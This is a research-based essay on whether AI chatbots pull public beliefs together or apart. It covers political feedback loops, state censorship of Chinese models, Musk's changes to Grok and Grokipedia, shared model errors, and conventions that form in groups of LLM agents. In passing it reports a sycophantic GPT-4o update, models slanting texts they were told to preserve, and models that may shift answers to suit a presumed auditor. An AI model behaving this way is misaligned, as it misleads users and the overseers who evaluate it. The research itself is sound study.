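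### Why some political scientists expect small effects

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. Most people follow little political news and will probably continue to do so, whatever tool they have, and public opinion is hard to shift durably on a large scale. On this view, the hoped-for convergence and the feared mass persuasion are both unlikely. It also predicts larger effects elsewhere, as AI makes content cheaper to produce for groups with few resources and as governments that control AI development build their preferred narratives into it.

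Williams is closer to this position than his thesis suggests. He claims an effect only "at the margin" and thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism. According to Hvylya's *Philosopher Explained How LLMs Could Undo the Damage*, he calls the whole argument "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of chatbots.

In the conspiracy experiments, a single conversation lowered belief by 11 to 15 points, which is a large effect and some evidence against expecting small effects everywhere. But the effect across a country can still be small if few believers ever have such a conversation. If one believer in twenty did, and each moved by 12 points, the average among all believers would fall by 0.6 points.

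### Writing that sounds alike

AI seems to have a clearer effect on how people write than on what they believe. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews research in which models polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays. The polished texts were more alike in complexity, and it became harder to predict the author's politics, personality, gender or age from them. College admission essays written entirely by models were also very similar to each other, even when researchers increased the randomness or asked the model to write as different people.

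Sourati and colleagues explain this convergence partly by how models learn. Training favours common patterns in the data over rare ones, and preference tuning narrows the range further. People then absorb the resulting style, and some of what they write with AI is used to train later models. The style tends to reflect the outlook of wealthy, educated, liberal Western men, and it creates what the review calls an "illusion of consensus".

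When an AI model edits a message, it can change the message's position as well as its style. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues had models from several families draft or improve texts on contested political topics. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that the models shifted the texts in similar directions, even when told to preserve the original meaning.

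Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that some standardisation makes communication easier. But variation in writing carries information about the writer, and people often use someone's choice of words to guess what they can take for granted with that person. If everyone on a street has an assistant tidy their messages, those messages will look more alike and reveal less about who holds which view. The neighbours could then overestimate how much they agree, even though their beliefs have not changed.

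### Similar answers, true answers and shared knowledge

Two people can get the same answer from a chatbot even if it is false, and even if neither knows that the other got it. Yet writers on both sides of this debate often treat similar answers as a shared reality.

| What happens on the street | Same answer | True answer | Neighbours know they share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assistants privately blame the pipe | Yes | Yes | No |
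| Both assistants privately blame the digger | Yes | No | No |
| Both neighbours reply to a public post that blames the digger | Yes | No | Yes |
| They read an accurate notice side by side | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots move people towards true beliefs. In the British study of political knowledge, people learned as much from researching a topic with a chatbot as from searching the internet. But Zvi, in *AI Companion Piece*, reports experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Smith, who welcomes convergence, cites the same research as a reminder that people's beliefs can converge without becoming more accurate.

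Chatbots do not create shared knowledge the way network television did. When most households on a street watched one of three newscasts at dinner time, a viewer could assume that her neighbours had heard the main news too, and that they assumed the same of her. Chatbot users cannot assume this, because the replies they receive are private.

They could still achieve something similar if everyone knew that chatbots gave everyone the same answers. Marta could then work out from her own reply what Owen had read. Personalisation prevents this even when their answers are the same, because she can no longer tell that they are. Matthews's example of Grok replying on X avoids the problem only because everyone in the thread can see those replies.

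Chatbots can also change how much people think they agree with each other without changing their opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), some participants talked to a chatbot that represented the other party but unexpectedly agreed with them. Afterwards, they felt warmer towards that party and thought its views were closer to their own, but their opinions on the issues did not change. Their new impression of the party could easily be wrong, because it came from a chatbot playing a part.

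*AI and Democratic Publics* urges researchers to pay less attention to deliberation and more to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. People who come to agree privately may not form such a public. If both assistants blame the old pipe, Marta and Owen have good reason to make a joint claim against the water company for the fence. But Marta remembers Owen blaming the digger and may not know he has changed his mind, so she may never suggest it.

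## How AI models can be pulled apart by their users, owners and governments

Chatbots can bring the two sides of Marta's street closer together only while the leading models give similar answers. Those answers could diverge, because companies retrain their models often and each company is under pressure from its own users, owner and government. If one company's model starts to answer differently from its rivals, the two private sources in the street model, *a* and *b*, move apart. Personalisation makes a single model answer Marta and Owen differently, but two separate models could do so without knowing anything about either person.

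### How users could drive models apart

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop, the *centrifugal alignment spiral*, that can drive models apart politically even if nobody wants partisan models. People choose a model partly by its politics. Its developer then trains it on feedback from its users, which moves it towards their politics. The models now differ more, which gives people a stronger reason to choose by politics.

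In a companion experiment, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one for a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the paid one. Overall, 71% of participants went back to a model they had preferred before. The researchers' figures imply a rate of about 77% among people who saw the brand names and 65% among those who saw neutral labels, so brand loyalty can explain only part of why people returned to the same model.

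To simulate the loop, Törnberg and colleagues needed a number for how strongly politics affects choice. They place users and models on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If one model sits at −*d* and another at *d*, their formula is

*g* = tanh(*αd*),

where *g* is the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who choose a given model, and *α* is users' sensitivity to politics. The function tanh rises almost in step with *αd* at first and levels off at 1, when everyone chooses by party. For *g* = 0.103 and *d* = 0.10,

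*α* = atanh(0.103) / 0.10 = 0.1034 / 0.10 ≈ 1.03.

With this value, about 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans would choose the model on the left. But nobody measured *d*, the distance users see between the models. If it were half as large, the same gap would require an *α* of 2.07. The 19.9-point gap gives an *α* of 2.02, or 4.03 if *d* is halved.

### What partisan feedback does to a model

For the second link, the researchers took two identical copies of a small open model and gave them feedback from different audiences. The model first wrote eight answers to each of 500 Pew survey questions, choosing one of the survey's options in each answer. Fifty simulated users per question then marked a best and a worst answer, based on how popular each option was in their party. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The researchers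 then asked both copies 160 new questions that divide the parties, and repeated the procedure five times for each of three models.

| Model | New questions on which the two copies chose different answers (average) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. The Qwen copies disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions even about topics that the researchers had left out of the training. This effect was less consistent in the other two models. With gentler training, the copies differed on far fewer questions, 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

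Training is partly random, so two copies would differ a little even with the same audience. The main experiment had no such pair for comparison, but a smaller experiment gives a rough idea of how much they would differ. In it, the researchers used an even smaller Qwen model and replaced a growing share of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
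|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

At 100%, both copies learned from the same mix of people, so the remaining 3.8% is probably due to chance. Each condition had only one run, but the fall is steep and steady. A company could pool feedback this way across its own products, but pooling it across rival companies would require shared data or standards.

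Companies train AI models on users' reactions. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* recounts that OpenAI promised to rely less on short-term feedback after withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025. So user feedback can change a model that millions of people use, and a developer can choose to limit that influence. Outsiders rarely learn whose feedback went into which model.

### When the spiral starts and when it dies out

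The simulation has 5,000 users and four models that begin close to the centre. In each of 100 rounds, users tend to choose a model near their own position. Each model then moves a small step towards the average feedback from its users, while *regularisation* pulls it back towards a common baseline. Under the standard settings, the models move apart and their audiences separate. A model that starts slightly to the left usually ends up on the left. Most of the divergence disappears when the feedback is shuffled so that users still choose nearby models but the models no longer learn from their own users.

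A stripped-down version shows what the spiral needs. Suppose there are only two models, at −*z* and *z*, and half the users are at −0.4 and half at 0.4. By the choice formula, the average user of the right-hand model is at 0.4 tanh(*αz*), or about 0.4*αz* when *z* is small. Feedback moves the model towards that point by a fraction *η* of the distance, and regularisation moves it back towards zero by a fraction *λ*:

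*z*(new) = *z* + *η*(0.4*αz* − *z*) − *λz*.

The gap between the models grows only if 0.4*αη* is larger than *η* + *λ*. With the simulation's standard values of *η* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.01, *α* has to be above 3. The choice experiment implies four values of *α*, and only 4.03 is high enough. That value combines the larger gap with the smaller assumed distance between models. Users' habit of returning to the same model could decide a borderline case. Törnberg and colleagues also find plausible scenarios above and below the threshold, and they don't predict that AI markets will split.

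They acknowledge other limits. The 90/10 audiences were a stress test, far more lopsided than a 10- or 20-point gap in choice would produce. Real feedback varies within each party, whereas their simulated users followed the party's most popular answer. Commercial developers also train much larger models by different methods. Nobody has tested whether people notice the differences this training creates and choose accordingly.

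### Models that follow their government's line

Deliberate differences are easier to find. In 2023, China issued rules requiring generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidding content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service that could influence public opinion. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The table shows how often the models refused when asked in Chinese.

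| Model | Refusals |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China, 2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China, 2025) | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China, 2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China, 2023) | 10% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0–2.8% |

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, but some answers were wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The Chinese and American models differed much less on less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability cannot explain the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu think regulation is an important cause but point out that their comparison cannot prove it.

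Newer models show the same pattern. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed only the country named in a request and found that Chinese models refused more often when the country was China than when it was a foreign or fictional place. This comparison within each model is more reliable than an average for each country, because they found that such averages depend heavily on which models are included. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would write social media posts making particular claims. All but one of the Chinese models were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to comply when the claim was factually grounded but critical of China than when it was harmless. The exception, GLM 5.2, shows that a Chinese developer can build a model without this gap.

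Researchers disagree about where national bias enters a model. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared models from seven developers before and after the second stage of training, in which developers refine a model's behaviour. They described disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft that had crossed a border, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. The second stage moved six of the seven models in the direction one would expect given the developer's home country. Alibaba's Qwen went from close to neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of China.

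The general pattern is weaker than that example. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split of at least six to one would still occur one time in eight. Qwen was also the only Chinese model to end up clearly on China's side. A model might also have a bias before the second stage that a multiple-choice test doesn't reveal.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces a different influence to the first stage, when models absorb text that governments control. It found that models favour governments more when questioned in the languages of countries with less press freedom. A Chinese speaker and an English speaker can therefore get different answers from the same American model. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) found differences both by the developer's region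 and by language.

A model's nationality seems to matter much less on subjects that a government doesn't care about. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on issues in that year's Swedish election. DeepSeek's positions were similar to those of Claude, Gemini and the French model Mistral. The two exceptions were both American. GPT was more neutral, and Grok differed on several proposals about migration, crime and gender.

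### Owners who change a model's politics

In July 2025, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* recounts this episode and cites a *New York Times* analysis that found Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half of a set of political questions between May and July.

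It is harder to change a model's politics as a whole. When Brookings gave Grok two political quizzes, one placed it well to the right of its earlier results, but the other classed it as an "establishment liberal". *AI's Political Architecture* reports on a survey in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to rate models' answers to contentious questions. Respondents judged Grok's answers to be the most left-leaning among the major models available in late summer 2025.

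By 2026, Grok seems to have moved away from its rivals. Burn-Murdoch's comparison put it on the centre-right. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of human ratings, found that liberals approved more than conservatives did of the default answers of every model except Grok, whose lean varied by issue. These results come from different versions of Grok and different methods, so they don't show a steady trend. A quiz forces a model to choose between fixed options, while survey respondents read a full answer. A model's answers may also shift to suit a presumed left-leaning auditor, as Törnberg and Schimmel found.

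The owners of two smaller chatbots set out to make them conservative. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, succeeded with its model Arya, which Brookings placed at the conservative end of both quizzes. But Arya changed its answer on 42.5% of questions when asked each one three times, and it often garbled the wording of the options. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, built its chatbot on the AI search engine Perplexity and had it cite mostly conservative outlets, but the chatbot's quiz answers were still left of centre.

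The US government has pushed in the same direction. An executive order restricts federal agencies to buying models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", and it treats ideas such as systemic racism as ideological bias. Brookings found no sign in its 2025 tests that any mainstream chatbot except Grok had moved to the right.

### Rival encyclopaedias

Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains that Grok writes and revises the articles and chooses their sources, while readers can only suggest corrections. People and other AI systems can use the encyclopaedia as a source, so an owner's influence can spread beyond the company's own chatbot.

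The two encyclopaedias rely on different evidence. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's and cited twice as many sources, a smaller share of which were rated reliable. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, a tiny fraction of its citations, while the English Wikipedia cited neither. Wikipedia's editors supplied some of the reliability ratings, which may favour Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that the encyclopaedias differ most on political and controversial subjects. It also describes an earlier study that found mostly left-leaning framing in both, though Grokipedia was modestly but consistently further to the right.

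A newer analysis, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026), suggests that Grokipedia describes liberal and conservative politicians from viewpoints that are further apart than Wikipedia's, rather than simply shifting to the right. It compared the two encyclopaedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. In both encyclopaedias, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seems, but this tendency is about twice as strong in Grokipedia. Its biographies of the most liberal politicians are further left than Wikipedia's.

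The encyclopaedias can also differ because one is out of date. *Grokipedia ne répond plus* (Guyot, 2026) reported in August that no Grokipedia article appeared to have changed since 24 April and that readers' corrections were piling up. By the end of September, Grok had begun to check articles again, according to *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (CHIP Online, 2026). In November, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) still found many errors, though Adair thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia's ability to find obscure details.

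At least everyone can read both encyclopaedias. If Marta and Owen each relied on a different one, they could compare the two articles about the water company and find where they differ.

### Mistakes that different models share

Separately built models have a great deal in common, including their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

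More accurate models had more of their mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Among the 71 models, having the same developer added only about two percentage points to the rate of agreement. If this continues, better models will make fewer errors, but comparing them with other models will be less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

Different AI models also make similar errors when forecasting events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known by the time of the study. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The paper suggests that the errors are similar because the models learned from much of the same internet text, went through similar preference tuning and have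 similar designs. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes of certain questions, which would make their results look more alike.

Developers can also train a model on a rival's answers, and it may then pick up the rival's mistakes. Outsiders can't easily tell when this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, but the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Truth Social's chatbot is a clearer case of a shared supplier. Its owner took the underlying system from another company, and much of that system's political slant came with it.

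*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each scores 50% overall, so a calculation using only their overall scores would predict that both are right or both are wrong on half the questions. The actual figure would be 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), although neither model has influenced the other.

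This is a good reason not to infer a common cause from agreement alone. It matters less for whether Marta and Owen hear the same thing, because if both assistants give the same plausible wrong answer, Marta and Owen still end up with the same false belief. Models are not interchangeable, though. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models and picked groups of five whose responses differed most in how they were put together. When these groups voted on answers, they made about 10% fewer errors than other groups of similar ability.

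### Whether users want a partisan model

Competition could also keep models similar if most people want the same kind of answer. Democrats, Republicans and independents in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people judged unslanted, although each party rated answers that leaned its way higher than the other party did.

This matters for the spiral because the simulated users in Törnberg and colleagues' experiment could not reward an answer for setting out both sides, since every answer had to be one of the survey's options. If real users reward balance, feedback from Marta's and Owen's sides of the street would push models in much the same direction.

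However, people may choose chatbots differently from how they rate them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) gave participants a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Both bots were openly partisan, so the result doesn't show how many people would have preferred a neutral one. Three-quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning bot, which suggests that politics was not the only consideration. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* mentions other research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their views, even though they learned less from them.

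Some companies may offer models to suit different political tastes. Hall told Stanford Graduate School of Business that having such a choice would lower the stakes, because no company would be dictating values to everyone. He also worried that people would pick a model that only confirmed what they already believed.

### Which pull is better evidenced

Evidence from real systems is broader for the forces that keep models similar than for those that pull them apart. Researchers have found shared errors across hundreds of models from many companies, most of which were not designed to agree. The main weakness of this work is that it mostly covers exam questions and forecasts, which have right answers. On politics, the Swedish comparison found that four of six leading chatbots, including one from China, were politically close to one another, but it covers only one election.

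Governments and owners have caused the clearest differences between models. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models is large and has lasted through several generations, but it is concentrated on subjects that matter to the Chinese state. Musk's changes to Grok show that an owner can alter particular answers within a day, and Grokipedia shows that an owner can put a rival account of public figures in front of readers. So far, Grok is the only mainstream chatbot for which there is good evidence of such steering by an owner. If Marta's and Owen's assistants came from different companies, they would probably give the same answer about the pipe unless one of the companies had an interest in it.

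Nobody has yet shown that users' feedback is making any deployed models diverge. Researchers could test for this by asking successive versions of each model the same political questions and checking whether its answers shift as its user base changes. They would need companies to disclose who uses their models and what feedback they train on. They would also have to exclude changes that an owner ordered, such as Grok's in July 2025, which could otherwise be mistaken for a response to its conservative users.

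## How groups of AI agents form conventions, and why groups end up with different ones

Groups of AI agents can come to behave differently even without pressure from users, owners or governments. Agents that often deal with each other need conventions, for example about what "reasonable cost" covers. Two groups that work these out separately may settle on different ones, as people do. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a survey of sharecropping in more than 300 Indian villages, where farmers paid rent with part of the harvest. Almost everyone within a village divided the crop on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages, even those with similar soil and rainfall.

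### The naming game, round by round

Most of the evidence on AI agents comes from the naming game, which researchers had already tried with people and with simple programs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents. All the agents in a group used the same model, which was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. The game goes like this:

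1. The software picks two agents at random and shows them the same ten letters, shuffled separately for each agent.
2. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. At its first meeting it has nothing to go on, so it guesses.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records both letters and the result. It holds five meetings, and each new one pushes out the oldest.
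5. The software picks another pair.

Each agent's instructions were to collect as many points as it could, with no mention of a group. Agents got no reward for agreeing with anyone outside their pair. Yet with every model, the agents in each group came to use a single letter.

If one agent plays Q and its partner plays M, both lose points, and each will probably try the other's letter next. In a version with only two letters, agents running Llama 3.1 switched 97.3% of the time after failing to match at their first meeting, and kept their letter 99.4% of the time after matching. If the agent that switched to M then meets one that has already matched on M, they match too. A letter with a few more users than the others produces more matches, and each match makes the agents involved more likely to keep it. A small lead that arose by chance therefore grows until the other letters disappear. With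 three of the four models, this happened within about 30 meetings per agent on average. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

### A preference that no single agent has

Each model's groups settled on some letters more often than others, even though all the letters were equally useful. This is partly because some agents have favourites from the start. When the choice included the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly began with A, and their groups settled on A. But when Ashery and colleagues offered ten letters without A, single agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 had no detectable favourite, and their groups still favoured some letters.

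The researchers traced how this happens in Llama 3.1 with only Q and M to choose from.

| Meeting | Chance that an agent picks M |
|---|---|
| First | 50.8% |
| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

The first two figures are consistent with no preference. The third is not, and it comes from how the model responds to a mixed history. An agent that played M against Q, and then Q against M, picks M next 85% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent with the opposite history would pick Q 85% of the time, but it does so only 45% of the time. Agents have such histories only after meeting others, so testing a fresh agent cannot detect this bias. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test groups for bias as well as single models.

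### Overturning a convention

Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always played the other one. Enough of these holdouts could convert everyone else. The smallest share that succeeded, called the critical mass, ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. One holdout among 48 agents was enough in a group running Llama 3, while a group running Llama 2 switched only when two-thirds of its agents were holdouts. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any holdouts.

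In a similar experiment with people, the critical mass was about 25%. The AI range makes the models look slightly more different than they are, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings and had a different time limit. Even so, a convention that is secure among one company's agents could be fragile among another's.

### Whether the models are recalling games they have read about

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerge spontaneously. They object that the game's software limits an agent's options to the last letter that matched, which makes further matches on that letter likely and the outcome trivial. They also object that models were trained on research about such games, so an agent may be copying what players do in published experiments (data leakage). To test for leakage,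 they described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating whatever had just worked, and many also predicted that the players would settle on one choice.

The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, replied the same year in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They argue that sticking to a successful letter would make agreement across the group harder, because different pairs succeed with different letters. When they asked models whether the description involved one opponent or a whole population, every answer was one opponent, so the models' advice was for a different game than the group was playing. The holdout experiments are also hard to explain as recitation. Agents using the textbook strategy in a settled group should keep the winning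 letter, but these agents switched to the holdouts' letter.

The reply shows that agents respond to what happens in the game, but it doesn't rule out that they learned how to respond from published research. In an independent test, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game with twelve small open models, ten of which formed conventions. In five whose records he examined closely, the first twenty meetings were all matches on the first name in the list, although random choices would match only one time in ten. He had shown every agent the list in the same order. When he shuffled it separately for each agent, these groups took 75 to 129 meetings to agree instead of 50, but still settled on the same name. The agents were biased towards that name from the start, and the shared order had let them match on it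 immediately.

Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists, so the order cannot explain their results. A shared preference could explain some of the results, but not those from models whose agents had no favourite when tested alone. The objection also bears more on whether AI agents resemble human societies than on whether groups diverge. An agent may have learned in training that players of such games end up agreeing, but it cannot work out from that whether to agree on Q or M.

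### Why large groups running different models disagree

Chance can lead two groups to different conventions only while the groups are small. To study groups far larger than was practical to run with live models, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, built a lookup table for each of four models. With two words to choose from, a meeting has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers its last five meetings can have 4⁵ = 1,024 different full memories. The researchers gave each model every possible memory and recorded how likely it was to answer with each word. Simulated agents then chose words with those probabilities, and the results closely matched those from live models.

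Small groups could settle on either word. As groups grew, they settled on one particular word increasingly often, and above a certain size they chose it every time they reached agreement. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Two very large groups that run the same model under the same conditions should therefore adopt the same convention, but two that run different models may not. When the words were "her" and "his", groups running Alibaba's Qwen or Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", and groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly identical leanings.

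A group can even settle on a convention that its members don't prefer individually. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing each company's model separately would therefore be a poor way to predict whether the companies' agents will agree.

### How connections and memory split a group

In the experiments above, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each agent only three partners. They ran 432 games on eight different networks, each with 16 agents using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four of the networks, which they call decentralised, had short paths between all the agents. The other four, which they call centralised, had tight clusters or go-betweens that kept some agents many steps apart. They also varied how many past meetings each agent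 remembered.

| Network and memory | Meetings that ended in a match, late in the game | Meetings before the number of letters in use settled |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised, 2 meetings remembered | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised, 10 meetings remembered | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised, 2 meetings remembered | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised, 10 meetings remembered | 89.1% | 190 |

The groups in the last row had split into clusters, and neighbouring clusters had settled on different letters. Within each cluster, agents kept seeing their letter confirmed and stopped changing. Almost nine in ten meetings still ended in a match, because agents mostly met members of their own cluster, so the row looks like quick success. An engineer who monitored only the success rate would not discover the split.

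The agents that connected clusters did worst. They met partners who used different letters, and with a longer memory they remembered more of these conflicting meetings. Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network, which may matter as companies give assistants more memory. The games stopped after 1,600 meetings, so groups using different letters might have merged later. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of the agents' situations to other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95% of them and GPT-4o mini did so in 94%. This is some evidence that the pattern is not specific to Gemini, but they did not rerun whole games with the other models, so it may still depend on the model.

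*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the lookup tables to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, and found that the network alone can change which word the agents settle on. The table shows the results for GPT-4o agents that had to choose between "she" and "he".

| Number of agents | Anyone can meet anyone | Each agent has four fixed partners |
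|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | "she" won 95% of runs | "he" won 71% of runs |
| 10,000 | "she" won all runs | "he" won 95% of runs |
| 100,000 | "she" won all runs | "he" won all runs |

The two populations ran the same model with the same instructions, and the larger they were, the more reliably they settled on different words. Such splits were rare. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. The network more often affected how quickly a population agreed, and agreement could take up to twelve times as long on the sparsest one.

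A group can still agree on one convention when each agent has few partners. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when all of them could meet, but always did when each had four fixed partners. When the researchers reshuffled the partners before every meeting, the agreement disappeared. The random networks in this study contain few tight clusters, which may be why a local agreement could spread rather than get stuck, as it did in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's centralised groups. The simulated agents also had only two words to choose from, not ten.

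In the most uneven of these networks, a few hubs had many partners and a great many agents had four or five partners each. The critical mass there depended heavily on where the holdouts were.

| Where the holdouts were | Median critical mass | In a group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At the hubs | 3% | about 260 agents |
| At random | 16% | about 1,600 agents |
| At the agents with fewest partners | 35% | about 3,490 agents |

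A few hundred holdouts in well-connected positions could therefore be enough to move one group's convention away from another's, without anyone hacking agents or altering the messages they send each other. These medians cover several models and word pairs, and individual cases ranged from groups that abandoned their convention unprompted to groups that gave it up only when every agent was a holdout.

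### Groups that differ in how generous they are

Letters and pronouns in a naming game are equally good choices, but some habits leave a group better or worse off. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used the donor game, in which agents decide how much of their resources to give to others. The recipient gains more than the giver gives up, so everyone prospers if everyone gives, but each agent has an incentive to take without giving. Twelve agents running the same model played twelve rounds, each following a one-sentence strategy it had written. The more successful half survived, and new agents read their advice before writing their own strategies. The experiment ran for ten generations.

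Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while groups running GPT-4o became less generous. Cooperation often collapsed in groups running Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude agents did so sparingly and ended up somewhat better off, but Gemini agents punished so much that they used up their resources.

It is less clear why the groups changed. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that its design cannot show how much of the change came from successful strategies surviving and how much from a model's tendency to write kinder or meaner strategies with each revision. Groups running the same model also had different outcomes, apparently because of small differences at the start. Whatever the cause, an agent from a generous group that met one from a stingy group could mistake the other's ordinary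 behaviour for cheating.

### Partners trained apart

Before language models were in wide use, researchers already knew that agents could fail when paired with unfamiliar partners. The standard test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and try to build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private code that agents can develop in training, in which one player hints "blue" to tell its partner to play the leftmost card. A new partner who thinks the hint is about colour will probably play the wrong card.

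Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured this problem by pairing agents from separate training runs of the same method, a test known as cross-play. They argued that agents that fail this test are unlikely to work with agents trained differently, or with people. Their proposed remedy, Other-Play, discourages codes that depend on arbitrary labels such as colour names. It raised cross-play scores, but they remained below the scores agents achieved with partners from their own training run. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports how agents trained with Other-Play did in three-player games.

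| Partners | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| The ones they trained with | 23.98 |
| Agents from other runs of the same training | 17.36 |
| A bot that imitates human players | 12.18 |

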